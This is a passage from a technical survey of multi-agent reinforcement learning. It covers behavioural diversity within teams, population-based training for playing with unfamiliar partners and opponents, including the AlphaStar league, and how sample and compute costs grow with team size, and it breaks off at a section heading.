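Team-mates with separate networks may still not learn a strategy that depends on behaving differently. In a game of tag, two chasers trained with IPPO and separate networks earned only slightly more than chasers with a shared network, and both pairs ran straight at the prey. The separate networks reached a behavioural diversity (SND) of 0.3 on their own, and using DiCo to force that same level changed nothing. Forcing an SND of 0.6 nearly doubled the reward, and the chasers learned to cut off escape routes and trap the prey in corners.

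In a last task, a large and a small agent, joined by a rod, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. When one gap became too narrow for the large agent, the success rates of both the shared and the separate networks fell to about half their earlier levels. The agents could not observe their own size, so the shared network could not determine which one should take the wide gap. The separate networks learned to assign the gaps correctly, and they retained this after the narrow gap widened, since their performance did not drop when it narrowed again.

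Bettini and colleagues trained the Pac-Men and tag agents independently and the football and wall agents with a central critic. Team diversity helped under both schemes, but they did not compare the schemes on the same task. Only the Pac-Men experiment included a shared network with agent identifiers, which most users of parameter sharing would add. The football results therefore do not show how much of the shared network's worse performance came from sharing and how much came from leaving out identifiers.

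### When the reward favours a mixed team

Amir and colleagues asked which rewards make a mixed team better than the best uniform one. In their model, each of N agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. An inner rule T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer rule U combines the scores into the team's reward:

$$R = U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big)$$

Here a_j lists the agents' efforts on task j. In a uniform team, every agent divides its effort in the same way. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward any team can earn minus the best reward a uniform team can earn.

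Whether a team benefits from specialists depends on whether a task's score rises or falls when the agents share the same total effort less evenly. A score function that rises is called Schur-convex, and one that falls is called Schur-concave. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to spend on two tasks. If a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts, agents who split their effort equally earn 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on each task, while specialists who each take a different task earn 1 on each. If the score is the sum of the square roots, agents who split their effort equally earn about 1.41 on each task, and the specialists still earn 1.

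Amir and colleagues proved that a mixed team never has an advantage when the inner rule is Schur-concave. They also proved that some mixed team always outperforms the best uniform team when the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule increases with every task score, unless the best uniform team puts all its effort into one task. The proof of the second result takes the best uniform team and concentrates each agent's effort on fewer tasks while keeping the total effort on every task the same, which raises the scores.

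The exception matters in the example with squares. If the reward is the sum of the two task scores, two agents working on the same task earn 1 + 1 = 2, as much as two specialists. If it is the lower of the two scores, the specialists earn 1 and the best uniform team earns 0.5. Specialists therefore outperform a uniform team only if the outer rule rewards covering several tasks.

The table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks under simple rules. The first number in each cell applies when agents can split their effort, and the second applies when each agent must choose one task.

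| Team reward | Task score: lowest effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Average task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Highest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The two-exit example belongs in the top right cell with indivisible choices, because one agent is enough for each exit and both exits need cover. The gain of 1 assumes that uniform agents all make the same choice and so earn nothing. If agents with a shared network each chose an exit by coin flip, they would earn one half on average, and the specialists' advantage would be only one half. In the middle cell of the top row, a mixed team gains only when effort is indivisible, because uniform agents can otherwise split their effort equally between the two tasks.

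Trained agents mostly followed these predictions. In matrix games with up to four agents and four tasks, the gaps between teams with separate and shared networks matched the formulas closely. In two embodied tasks, reaching goals and tag, clear gains appeared only where the theory predicted them. The predictions also held in a football drill where the analysed reward was only part of the total. A search algorithm that adjusted the reward to widen the gap found the same combination, a convex inner rule and a concave outer one, even when it started from the opposite. All these experiments used MAPPO.

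The model leaves out how actions change the world, though those changes can also make specialisation useful. It assumes equally capable agents and describes the best possible teams, which learning may not find.

### Tasks where team diversity does not help

In theory, some familiar tasks give a mixed team no advantage. In the Colonel Blotto game, several commanders distribute troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent, and the side that sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Only the team's total at each battlefield matters, so identical commanders can do as well as specialised ones.

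During training, separate networks can even do worse than a shared one. When all agents had to choose the same goal, the theoretical gain from separate networks was zero, but the measured gain was slightly negative. In a matrix game with eight agents and eight tasks, the gain fell to −0.75, on a scale where the best possible reward is 1, although it varied widely between runs. Each separate network had to learn the same choice on its own. Amir and colleagues report that longer training removes the deficit in these games.

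Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the best level of diversity changes with the task. Their method makes small, regular changes to DiCo's target during training and moves it in whichever direction raises the team's return. They trained three agents with IPPO, five times for each setting. The target settled near 0 when the agents had to navigate to one common goal, at about 0.8 with two goals, and at 1.2 to 1.3 with three. In a task where the agents balance an object on a platform, the best level was 0 whatever the object's mass. Agents that were free to differ and had no target grew more diverse as their reward fell, and their performance collapsed with the heaviest object.

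The method searches locally, so it could miss a better diversity level further away. However, 0 also did best in a separate search over fixed targets on the balancing task, and in the three-goal task the method reached the same range from starting values of 0, 0.5 and 1.0.

A single SND value also doesn't show where the differences lie. Three agents with equal spreads and mean actions of 0, 0 and 0.3 have the same SND as three with 0, 0.15 and 0.3, although two agents in the first team act alike and the third differs. In *Structured Diversity Control*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided agents into groups and controlled a weighted mixture of the distances within and between groups. They tested this in a chase where seven pursuers had to wear down the shields of two targets, so members of a group did best by attacking together. With a target of 0.3 for both methods, the grouped teams finished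 sooner than DiCo teams, which often spread their attacks too thinly. Yang and colleagues report episodes up to 12.8 per cent shorter in such tasks.

The equal targets make the comparison look more controlled than it is, because the grouped method applies its target to its own weighted measure rather than to ordinary SND. With a weight of 0.9 on differences between groups, groups of three and four pursuers, and no differences within groups, a weighted score of 0.3 corresponds to an ordinary SND of only about 0.19. The designers also told the grouped method which pursuers belonged together, which DiCo was not told.

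### Behaviour that follows events

SND and DiCo attach each policy to a particular agent. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour should depend on what has just happened in the task, such as a door opening or a team-mate failing, and that any agent should be able to take any role.

In the example from Büchi and colleagues, two agents swap roles halfway through an episode. At every moment, one performs behaviour a and the other performs behaviour b. Averaged over the episode, both agents have the same half-and-half policy, so an SND computed from those averages is zero. A team that never swaps gets a positive score for the same division of labour. The entropy identity has the same weakness if an observer pools a whole episode, since the swapping team then looks the same as the coin-flippers.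 Büchi and colleagues acknowledge that computing SND separately at each moment avoids the problem, so their objection is mainly to tying one policy to each agent.

They instead measure the average distance between the behaviours in use, regardless of which agent is using them. When an event occurs, a second network takes the event and all the agents' observations as input, and outputs a small adjustment to the shared policy for each agent. These adjustments stay fixed until the next event.

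The clearest test is the Pressure Plate task, in which one of three agents holds down a plate to keep a door open while the other two pass through. One of those two must then hold down a second plate so the first agent can follow. Of the five methods tested, only the event-driven one completed the task. When the second network assigned behaviours only once, at the start, the last agent stayed stuck behind the door.

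This result does not isolate the value of separating behaviour from identity, because the stored adjustment also acts as a memory of the latest event. An agent cannot tell the phase of the task from its current view, and Büchi and colleagues accept that a policy with enough memory could in principle do the same as their method. Their ablations on three other tasks are more informative. In a navigation task, replacing their measure with SND lowered the median completion rate from 96 to 85 per cent, and assigning behaviours only once lowered it to 88. The full method also varied much less between its five training runs.

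In the football task used to test the event-driven method, that method succeeded nearly every time, while DiCo and the other baselines almost never did. DiCo teams had done well in the football games of Bettini and colleagues, which had different team sizes and starting positions, so some of this gap may come from the set-up. The researchers estimate diversity from behaviours across many parallel copies of the game, so differences between copies could in principle help to meet the diversity target even if team-mates within one copy behaved alike.

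The method also needs more joint information than most joint training does. Designers must define the events in advance, and the network that assigns behaviours needs every agent's observations during the task itself. Unlike a trained MAPPO team, these agents therefore depend on a central component whenever an event occurs.

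## Diversity across a population of partners and opponents

Agents that train together learn one another's habits, which can make them poor partners for anyone else. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes agents in the cooking game Overcooked that trained with copies of themselves and learned to use one particular pot. When such an agent cooks with a person who fills the other pots, it stands waiting for soup from its own. Training with a varied population of partners should make an agent depend less on any one partner's habits. The same reasoning applies to opponents.

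### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much independent learners depend on the partners they trained with. They ran the same two-player experiment several times, changing only the random seed, so that each run produced a pair of agents. Then they matched player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, and recorded each pair's total reward, averaged over 100 episodes, in a square table. The cells on the diagonal hold pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. If D̄ is the average on the diagonal and Ō the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

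$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

A loss of 0 means that strangers play as well together as training partners, and a loss of 1 means that they earn nothing.

The main test was laser tag, a game in which each of two agents sees only part of the map and earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. Two other games used the same kind of grid. In gathering, agents collect apples, and in pathfind, each agent earns a point when both have reached their destinations. Every agent had its own network.

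| Game | Training partners | Strangers | Loss | Loss after training against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 1 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, map 2 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The loss percentages are as published, although the published averages for map 2 give losses of 60.7 and 13.1 per cent. Either way, the loss grew as the maps became larger and the agents saw less of them. It was negligible in gathering and pathfind, presumably because those games need little coordination.

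The reward in the table is the sum of both players' points, although laser tag is not a team game. Pairs that trained together had learned to play in a way that let both score often, but this stopped working when either player faced an opponent it had not trained with.

The last column shows the effect of training against a pool. Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) with a fixed number of levels, where the agents at each level learn to respond to a mixture of policies from the lower levels. On map 3, three levels cut the loss from 71.7 to 24.6 per cent, five to 15.6, and ten to 15.0. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels.

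The test also works with more players, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five training runs of a four-player game give 625 ways to fill the four positions, and in only five of those were all four players trained together. Lanctot and colleagues suggest sampling some of the other combinations.

### Independent learners that coped with a stranger

The December 2025 study *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* reached a more favourable conclusion about independent learning. Its test environment, HeMAC, has two observers and two drones that chase moving targets. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. The IPPO agents shared no networks.

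The study compared IPPO with a method that deliberately varied each agent's team-mates. Every agent had three policies, one each trained with PPO, deep Q-learning and an actor-critic method without clipping, and the program picked one at random for each episode. For the final test, the researchers replaced one policy in each episode with one trained with a fourth algorithm, a variant of deep Q-learning. The table gives the average reward and its standard deviation.

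| Method | Usual team-mates | One unfamiliar team-mate |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating policies | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| One network for the drones, one for the observers | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

IPPO agents lost no reward when an unfamiliar agent joined their team. The researchers suggest that training with team-mates who keep changing as they learn stops an agent from relying on fixed habits. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agents in the laser tag experiment also trained with partners who were still learning, and they lost at least a third of their reward.

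Other differences between the experiments probably matter more. Lanctot and colleagues replaced an agent's only partner, while the HeMAC test replaced one agent in a team of four. HeMAC's targets also move at random, so agents have to react to what they see and a memorised routine is less useful. In that respect, the task may be closer to gathering than to laser tag. A test more like the 2017 one would swap drones and observers between separately trained IPPO teams.

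The researchers describe the advantage of rotating policies as not statistically significant because the standard deviations overlap. Overlap is a weak test because a standard deviation measures how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty of an average also depends on the number of episodes. With spreads this large, about 106 independent episodes per method would make the 45-point gap in the last column significant. The benefit of rotation is therefore unresolved, and rotation used three times as many training steps. The shared networks scored about zero even with their usual team-mates, so their score with a stranger can't be used to judge how much they depend on their partners.

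### Larger populations

A population can become diverse even when its agents aren't rewarded for diversity. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games, and also a population of 16 in one of the games. They drew the players for each training episode at random from the population, so a population of one is ordinary self-play.

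McKee and colleagues measured variety by expected action variation, which runs from 0 to 1. It uses the total variation distance to compare the action probabilities of two randomly chosen population members in the same state. The measure rose with population size in all four games. They attribute this to the agents' different random starting points and separate exploration.

To test play with strangers, they put agents from one population into groups from another.

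| Game | Players | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch: collect apples, which regrow only if some remain nearby | 6, mixed motives | None |
| Traffic Navigation: reach goals without colliding | 8, coordination | None |
| Overcooked: cook and deliver soup | 2, shared reward | Higher scores |
| Capture the Flag | 2 against 2 | Stronger teams |

In Capture the Flag, as with the levels in laser tag, the first additional partner helped most. The Elo rating, a measure of playing strength from chess, rose from 751 for self-play to 936 for a population of two, 1,123 for eight and 1,145 for 16. Under the Elo formula, agents from a population of two would beat the self-play agents about 74 per cent of the time, while agents from a population of 16 would beat those from a population of eight only about 53 per cent of the time.

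More variety in actions does not always make an agent better with strangers, as HarvestPatch shows. Its players can harvest apples without agreeing on a convention, much as in gathering. McKee and colleagues also note that different actions can lead to the same outcome, so their measure may count differences that don't matter to a partner.

Differences in agents' motives can also make a population's behaviour more varied. In HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues gave each agent in some populations of four an extra motive to keep a target balance between its own reward and the group's. Behaviour varied significantly more than in a population without this motive when the members had different targets, but not when they all had the same one.

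### Rewarding difference from the average

Other methods make a population diverse on purpose. Zhao and colleagues defined the diversity of a population of n policies as the members' average entropy plus the average distance between pairs of members. Because that takes a lot of computation and has no upper limit, they maximise a simpler quantity that never exceeds it, the entropy of the population's average policy:

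$$\mathrm{PE} = H(\bar\pi), \qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \pi_i(a\mid s)$$

In practice, each agent's reward at every step becomes

$$R(s,a) - \alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

where α sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose four of five members always use the left pot and the fifth always uses the right one. The average policy then chooses left with probability 0.8, and the bonus before weighting is 0.22 for going left and 1.61 for going right. Each member has a reason to try whatever the others seldom do.

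Each member of the population learns by playing with a copy of itself. Zhao and colleagues then train another agent with partners from the finished population, more often choosing those with whom it scores badly. They also add earlier, less skilled versions of each member to the pool of partners.

The agent outperformed five alternatives in all five Overcooked kitchens when paired with a model trained to imitate people. Paired with real people, it had the highest average score of the methods tested, about the same as two people playing together. For two baselines, the results with people came from an earlier study that used the same procedure. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners made the agent worse.

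The bonus rewards a population whose members act at random as well as one made up of different specialists, since both raise the entropy of the average policy, as the entropy identity for teams implies. In one kitchen with α at 0.04, Zhao and colleagues report a population entropy of 1.791. The maximum for the game's six actions is ln 6, or about 1.792, so the average policy was almost uniform. Five members that each acted deterministically could reach at most ln 5, or about 1.61, so at least some of the entropy came from randomness within the members.

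### Rewarding poor cross-play

Two partners can also behave differently without requiring different behavior from the agent that works with them. If two partners always walk to the same corner by separate routes, the best response to both is to go to that corner. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. Their method, BRDiv, measures diversity by reward instead of by actions.

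BRDiv trains K partner policies and, for each of them, a second policy that learns the best response to it. The entry C_ij in a K × K cross-play matrix is the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. The method maximises

$$\mathrm{BRDiv} = \sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i\ne j}\big[(C_{ii}-C_{ij}) + (C_{ii}-C_{ji})\big]$$

The first sum rewards partners that play well with their own best response. The second rewards pairs in which one partner's best response does badly with the other partner.

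In one of the test games, two agents on a 5 × 5 grid earn a reward when they stand on the same corner. Two corners pay 1 and the other two pay 0.75. Take pools of two partners, and assume that agents who aim for different corners earn nothing:

| Pool | Returns with own best response | Returns when best responses are swapped | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes to the same corner worth 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
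| Two different corners worth 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 6 |
| One corner worth 1 and one worth 0.75 | 1 and 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 5.25 |

A measure based on the agents' paths could rate the first pool as highly diverse, but BRDiv ranks it last. BRDiv ranks the third pool higher, even though one of that pool's partners earns less, because an agent that trains with the third pool has to learn to follow its partner.

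Rahman and colleagues generated partners with BRDiv and three other methods, two of which rewarded differences in behaviour. They trained a learner on each set of partners, using five seeds, and tested it with partners it had not trained with. BRDiv was the most reliable method in the corner game and in level-based foraging, where its partners learned to collect three objects in different orders. In a cooking game, learners trained with BRDiv's partners did worse than the others when paired with hand-written partners that could do only part of the task. BRDiv requires every partner to play well with its own best response, so its pools contain few weak partners.

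The formula also fails to distinguish incompatible conventions from obstruction. A partner that recognised an unfamiliar best response and then stopped cooperating would lower the cross-play entries just as effectively as one with a different but sensible plan.

BRDiv depends on joint training. One central critic estimates every entry in the matrix from both players' histories, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the pool size. The resulting learner still acts on its own observations, much like an agent trained with MAPPO.

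### Comparing teams instead of team-mates

When each population member is a whole team, a designer has to decide which agents to compare. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, work with teams of two and three in Overcooked. They compare each agent with the agents in the same position on other teams and give agent i the bonus

$$r_i^{\mathrm{div}} = -\log\max\big(\bar\pi^i(a^i\mid o^i),\,\epsilon\big)$$

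where π̄^i is the average policy of all the agents in position i, and ε is a small constant that keeps the bonus finite.

In the two-exit task, two agents succeed if they leave by different exits. Suppose that in nine out of ten teams agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right, while in the tenth they do the reverse. Averaged across teams, agent 1's policy goes left with probability 0.9. The bonus for agent 1 is therefore 0.11 in the nine ordinary teams and 2.30 in the unusual team. The larger bonus encourages other teams to try the rarer convention.

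If the average pooled both positions, left and right would each have a probability of one half, and every agent would receive the same bonus of 0.69. Rewarding team-mates for differing would also give every agent the same bonus, because the members of each team already differ as much as they can. System Neural Diversity, which compares the members of one team, would likewise give all ten teams the same score. Yet a newcomer who practised position 2 only with the nine ordinary teams would learn to always go right, and would fail with agent 1 from the tenth.

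Team diversity and population diversity can therefore vary separately. The table adds a second task, in which two agents succeed only if they meet at the same landmark.

| | All teams use the same convention | Teams use different conventions |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform teams** | Every team meets at the left landmark | Half the teams meet at the left landmark, half at the right |
| **Mixed teams** | In every team, agent 1 takes the left exit and agent 2 the right | Half the teams do this, and half do the reverse |

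The top right cell is a diverse population of uniform teams. Zhao and colleagues' method produces one because each member trains with a copy of itself while the bonus pushes it away from the other members. The bottom left cell is a uniform population of mixed teams. A method that controls only the diversity within each team, such as Diversity Control (DiCo), could produce one if every training run found the same division of labour. Agents from different runs would then play well together as long as each kept its position, so a low joint-policy correlation loss does not show that agents could adapt to a new convention.

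Sheng and Paleja argue that diverse partners are not enough, because no pool can cover everything a person might do. They add one reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a team-mate more likely, and another for steering play towards patterns that high-scoring teams used. With partners run by a language model prompted to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic, their agent averaged 186.9, compared with 133.7 for the maximum-entropy method. In tests with 30 people, where one agent teamed up with one or two people, it scored significantly higher than both baselines in one of three kitchens for each team size. The maximum-entropy baseline already rewards differences across its population, so the advantage over it probably comes from the added rewards.

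*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason not to rely on a varied pool. The benchmark uses BRDiv and three other methods to generate partners for a harder version of Overcooked, in which agents see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes. Jing and colleagues trained sequence models on records of play with these partners to work out a new partner's habits from the recent history of the game. With unfamiliar hand-written partners, the models often did worse than random baselines, and they did not improve over more episodes. These models learned from recorded games, so the result does not rule out better adaptation by agents that train with the pool directly.

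### The AlphaStar league

Unlike an unfamiliar partner, an unfamiliar opponent may look for weaknesses. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the full game of StarCraft II, in a population called a league. Players in this game manage an economy and an army and choose one of three races, so they have many more possible strategies than in the small battles of SMAC.

The league had twelve learning agents. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft II project, gives the make-up as one main agent for each race, each with one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, the learners added frozen copies of themselves to the league as permanent opponents. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) lists who trained against whom:

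| Agent | Number | Opponents in training | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | All frozen players, and itself | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The main agents | Find flaws in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players | Find flaws in the league as a whole |

Exploiters could return to their starting point, a network trained on human games, whenever they added a copy of themselves to the league. This helped them find a new weakness instead of refining their attack on the last one.

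An exploiter can help train a main agent even if other opponents can easily beat it. In rock-paper-scissors, a main exploiter facing a main agent that plays rock too often would learn to play only paper. Anyone who played scissors would beat the exploiter every time, but training against a frozen copy of it would keep discouraging the main agent from overplaying rock. The exploiter is in effect a learned estimate of the best response that defines exploitability. DeepMind said such agents "take one for the team", in a passage quoted in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*.

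Frozen opponents also make learning easier. A league exploiter faces players that no longer change, so its environment is stationary until the league adds another player. The league also keeps old strategies available as opponents, whereas a main agent that trained only against its latest self could cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat each one after it disappeared.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players, according to the 2019 paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Because it also learned from records of human games, its rank does not measure how much the league contributed. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* provides more direct evidence that the agents took on different roles. It grouped 888 agents from the final league by their results against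 one another, and many of the specialised exploiters formed a separate cluster from most of the main agents and league exploiters.

Later work suggests that having exploiters does not guarantee variety. The TStarBot-X researchers trained a smaller league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept improving, but the researchers found that the strategic diversity and strength of the whole league were significantly limited. The 2023 study *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave its exploiters explicit goals. These exploiters found weaknesses in the main agent and the league much better than AlphaStar's, which had none.

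## How the costs grow with the number of agents

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions, but only 50 individual ones. Adding an eleventh agent raises the joint actions to almost 49 million and the individual actions to 55.

This count matters most for a table of joint-action values, which needs 9,765,625 entries per state with ten agents. The team also has to try a joint action to learn its value. At one attempt per millisecond, trying each joint action once in a single state would take ten agents about 2.7 hours and twenty agents about 3,000 years. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls naive joint-action Q-learning "rarely practical" for this reason.

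A centralised critic grows much more slowly because a neural network can take the joint action as input instead of storing an entry for every possible joint action. The table assumes 20 observation features and five action features per agent, and 64 units in the critic's first layer.

| Agents | Joint actions | Individual actions | Inputs to one critic | First-layer weights, one critic per agent |
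|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 | 250 | 160,000 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 100 | 500 | 640,000 |
| 100 | about 10⁷⁰ | 500 | 2,500 | 16,000,000 |

The last column grows with the square of the team's size because a larger team has more critics and each critic has more inputs. MADDPG, an early method with centralised critics, uses this design. MAPPO usually trains one critic for the whole team, so it has fewer weights, though the critic's input still grows with the team.

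Factorised values are cheaper. QMIX needs only 50 utilities per state for ten agents, and its mixing network gains one input per extra agent.

An independent learner's network stays the same size only if its observation does. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), an IQL baseline grows by 768 parameters for every agent in the population. At 1,000 agents it has about 810,000 parameters, 23 times as many as the study's own PPO model, which grows by about eight per agent.

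### Ways round the full list

*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) gives each MADDPG critic only the observations and actions of the k nearest agents, which fixes the size of the critic's input. The program still computes the distance between every pair of agents, but this simple arithmetic takes far less computation than multiplying larger matrices. In the paper's timings, the modified method's speed advantage widened beyond 45 agents.

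Jensen and Goppelsroeder tested performance on much smaller teams, with three to nine agents and k set to 2. In a cooperative task where agents spread out over landmarks, teams trained with restricted critics earned at least as much reward as those trained with full critics. The advantage was largest with five agents and shrank in larger teams. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect full critics to perform better eventually, because restricted critics discard more information as teams grow. In a task with an adversary, they found no significant difference.

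A single controller can also avoid the full list by choosing the agents' actions in sequence. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved that the advantage of a joint action equals a sum with one term per agent:

$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\big(s,(a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}),a_i\big)$$

Each term is the gain from agent i's action when the earlier agents' actions are known and the later agents follow their current policies. Ten agents with five actions each can therefore improve their joint action by making ten choices among five actions.

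Agents that choose in sequence can still miss the best combination of actions. In the climbing game, if A chooses first while B's current policy is random, A prefers a2, which has an average reward of 3.67. B then knows A's choice and picks b1, so they receive 6 instead of the possible 11.

### The curse of multiagents

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call the exponential growth in joint actions the "curse of multiagents". It also affects how many episodes an algorithm needs. They compare their method with the best earlier guarantee for general games, which belonged to a central algorithm that estimated the rules of the whole game. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of episodes that suffice to come within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium are

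$$\text{central: } \frac{H^4S^2\prod_i A_i}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{V-learning: } \frac{H^5S\,\max_i A_i}{\epsilon^2}$$

for a game with H steps and S states, where agent i has A_i actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the product is 9,765,625 and the maximum is 5. An eleventh agent multiplies the central bound by five but changes V-learning's only through a logarithm.

V-learning avoids the product of the agents' action counts because no agent stores values for actions. For each state and step, an agent keeps one value and a bandit algorithm, a rule for repeatedly choosing among options. After acting, the agent moves the stored value towards its reward plus the value of the next state, with a bonus that encourages exploration. It then passes the outcome to the bandit algorithm for that state, without needing to see what the other agents did. Jin and colleagues use bandit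 algorithms that have low regret even when the payoffs change arbitrarily, so this guarantee still holds while the other agents learn.

For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues cite H³SA₁A₂/ε² as the best bound for a centralized method. If both players have A actions, the bound for V-learning, the independent method, is lower only when A is greater than H². In a ten-step game, that means more than 100 actions per player.

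In games with general rewards, the players need shared random bits to use what they have learned. At each step, a player draws one of the earlier episodes that visited the current state and follows the policy from that episode. All players must draw the same episodes, except in zero-sum games, where each player can draw separately. Storing the old policies takes memory in proportion to the number of training episodes.

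V-learning's bound also depends on its goal, which is only to find an equilibrium, not the best outcome. Suppose ten team-mates earn 1 for one secret combination of actions and 0 for any other. Any algorithm, central or independent, may have to try millions of combinations to find it. But most combinations that earn 0 are already equilibria, because no agent can reach the reward by changing its action alone. V-learning can therefore meet its guarantee quickly without finding the reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* that in general games, finding even a Nash equilibrium can require a number of samples exponential in the number of players.

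Central control alone does not cause the curse. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster et al., 2023) shows that a central algorithm can find a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game in about (A₁ + A₂)/ε² rounds. The number of rounds grows with the product A₁A₂ when an algorithm tries to estimate the whole game. The paper leaves open how large the gap between the best central and the best independent algorithms can be.

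### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so keeping a table of values for every state is impractical for most real problems. Values are usually estimated from features of the state instead. Earlier theoretical work used a single function of the state and the joint action, which made the cost exponential in the number of agents again. In 2023, two groups instead gave each agent its own linear function of the state and its own action, averaging over the other agents' behaviour.

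| Result | Samples needed, by accuracy ε | Dependence on the number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* | ε⁻⁴ | None, apart from logarithms |
| Wang and colleagues | ε⁻² | Fifth power |
| *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) | ε⁻² | Logarithmic |

Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples when the bound scales as ε⁻⁴ and four times as many when it scales as ε⁻². The fifth power of the number of actions per agent multiplies the bound by 100,000 when that number is ten. All three bounds grow only polynomially with the number of agents.

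Both 2023 methods use policy replay, in which the agents store old policies rather than old experience and run them again to collect fresh data. The agents have to do this together, so they are independent more in their value functions than in their training. Cui and colleagues describe IPPO's good results as surprising because an individual value function does not track changes in the other agents' policies. Their theorem does not explain those results, because it requires values that are linear in known features, and IPPO uses neural networks.

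### Noise from a shared reward

Independent learners avoid the joint-action count, but a shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows. Suppose each of N agents picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the team's reward R is the number of agents that picked 1. Picking 1 instead of 0 always adds exactly 1. But an agent that sees only the total also sees the effect of its N − 1 team-mates' random choices, each with a variance of ¼:

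$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a_i) = \frac{N-1}{4}$$

If the agent averages its results over n episodes, half with each action, the standard error of the estimated benefit is √((N − 1)/n). The agent needs 4(N − 1) episodes for the true benefit of 1 to be twice the standard error. That is 4 episodes in a team of two, 36 in a team of ten and 3,996 in a team of 1,000. Rewarding agents with the team's average instead of its total doesn't help, because it shrinks the benefit and the noise by the same factor.

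In this example, a difference reward removes the noise from team-mates' actions. It subtracts what the team would have earned if agent i had picked 0, which leaves a_i. COMA's per-agent baseline leaves a_i − ½, which doesn't depend on the team-mates' actions either. When actions interact, as when two robots push one door, both signals still vary with the partner's action.

Kuba and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They compared policy gradients that use a joint critic with gradients that use an exact independent critic:

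$$\text{joint critic: extra variance} \le \frac{(N-1)(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2} \qquad \text{COMA: extra variance} \le \frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Here ε is the largest advantage that any single agent's action can have, and B bounds how strongly one sampled action can affect the policy's parameters. The joint critic's limit grows with the number of agents, while COMA's does not.

The apparent advantage of independent critics in this result depends on the assumption that they are already exact. In the counting game, an exact independent critic already reflects that picking 1 adds 1. A real one has to learn this from the noisy totals, which takes the 4(N − 1) episodes. A critic that takes every agent's action as input does not treat the team-mates' choices as noise, but it has to learn a function of all the actions.

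COMA's baseline leaves in the gradient noise that comes from the agent's own exploration. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimises this noise; it gives more weight to rarely chosen actions. When they added it to multi-agent PPO, the variation in gradient size fell by about two thirds on the StarCraft map 3s_vs_5z but by only 9 per cent in a simulated cheetah controlled by six agents.

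### What larger teams do to learning

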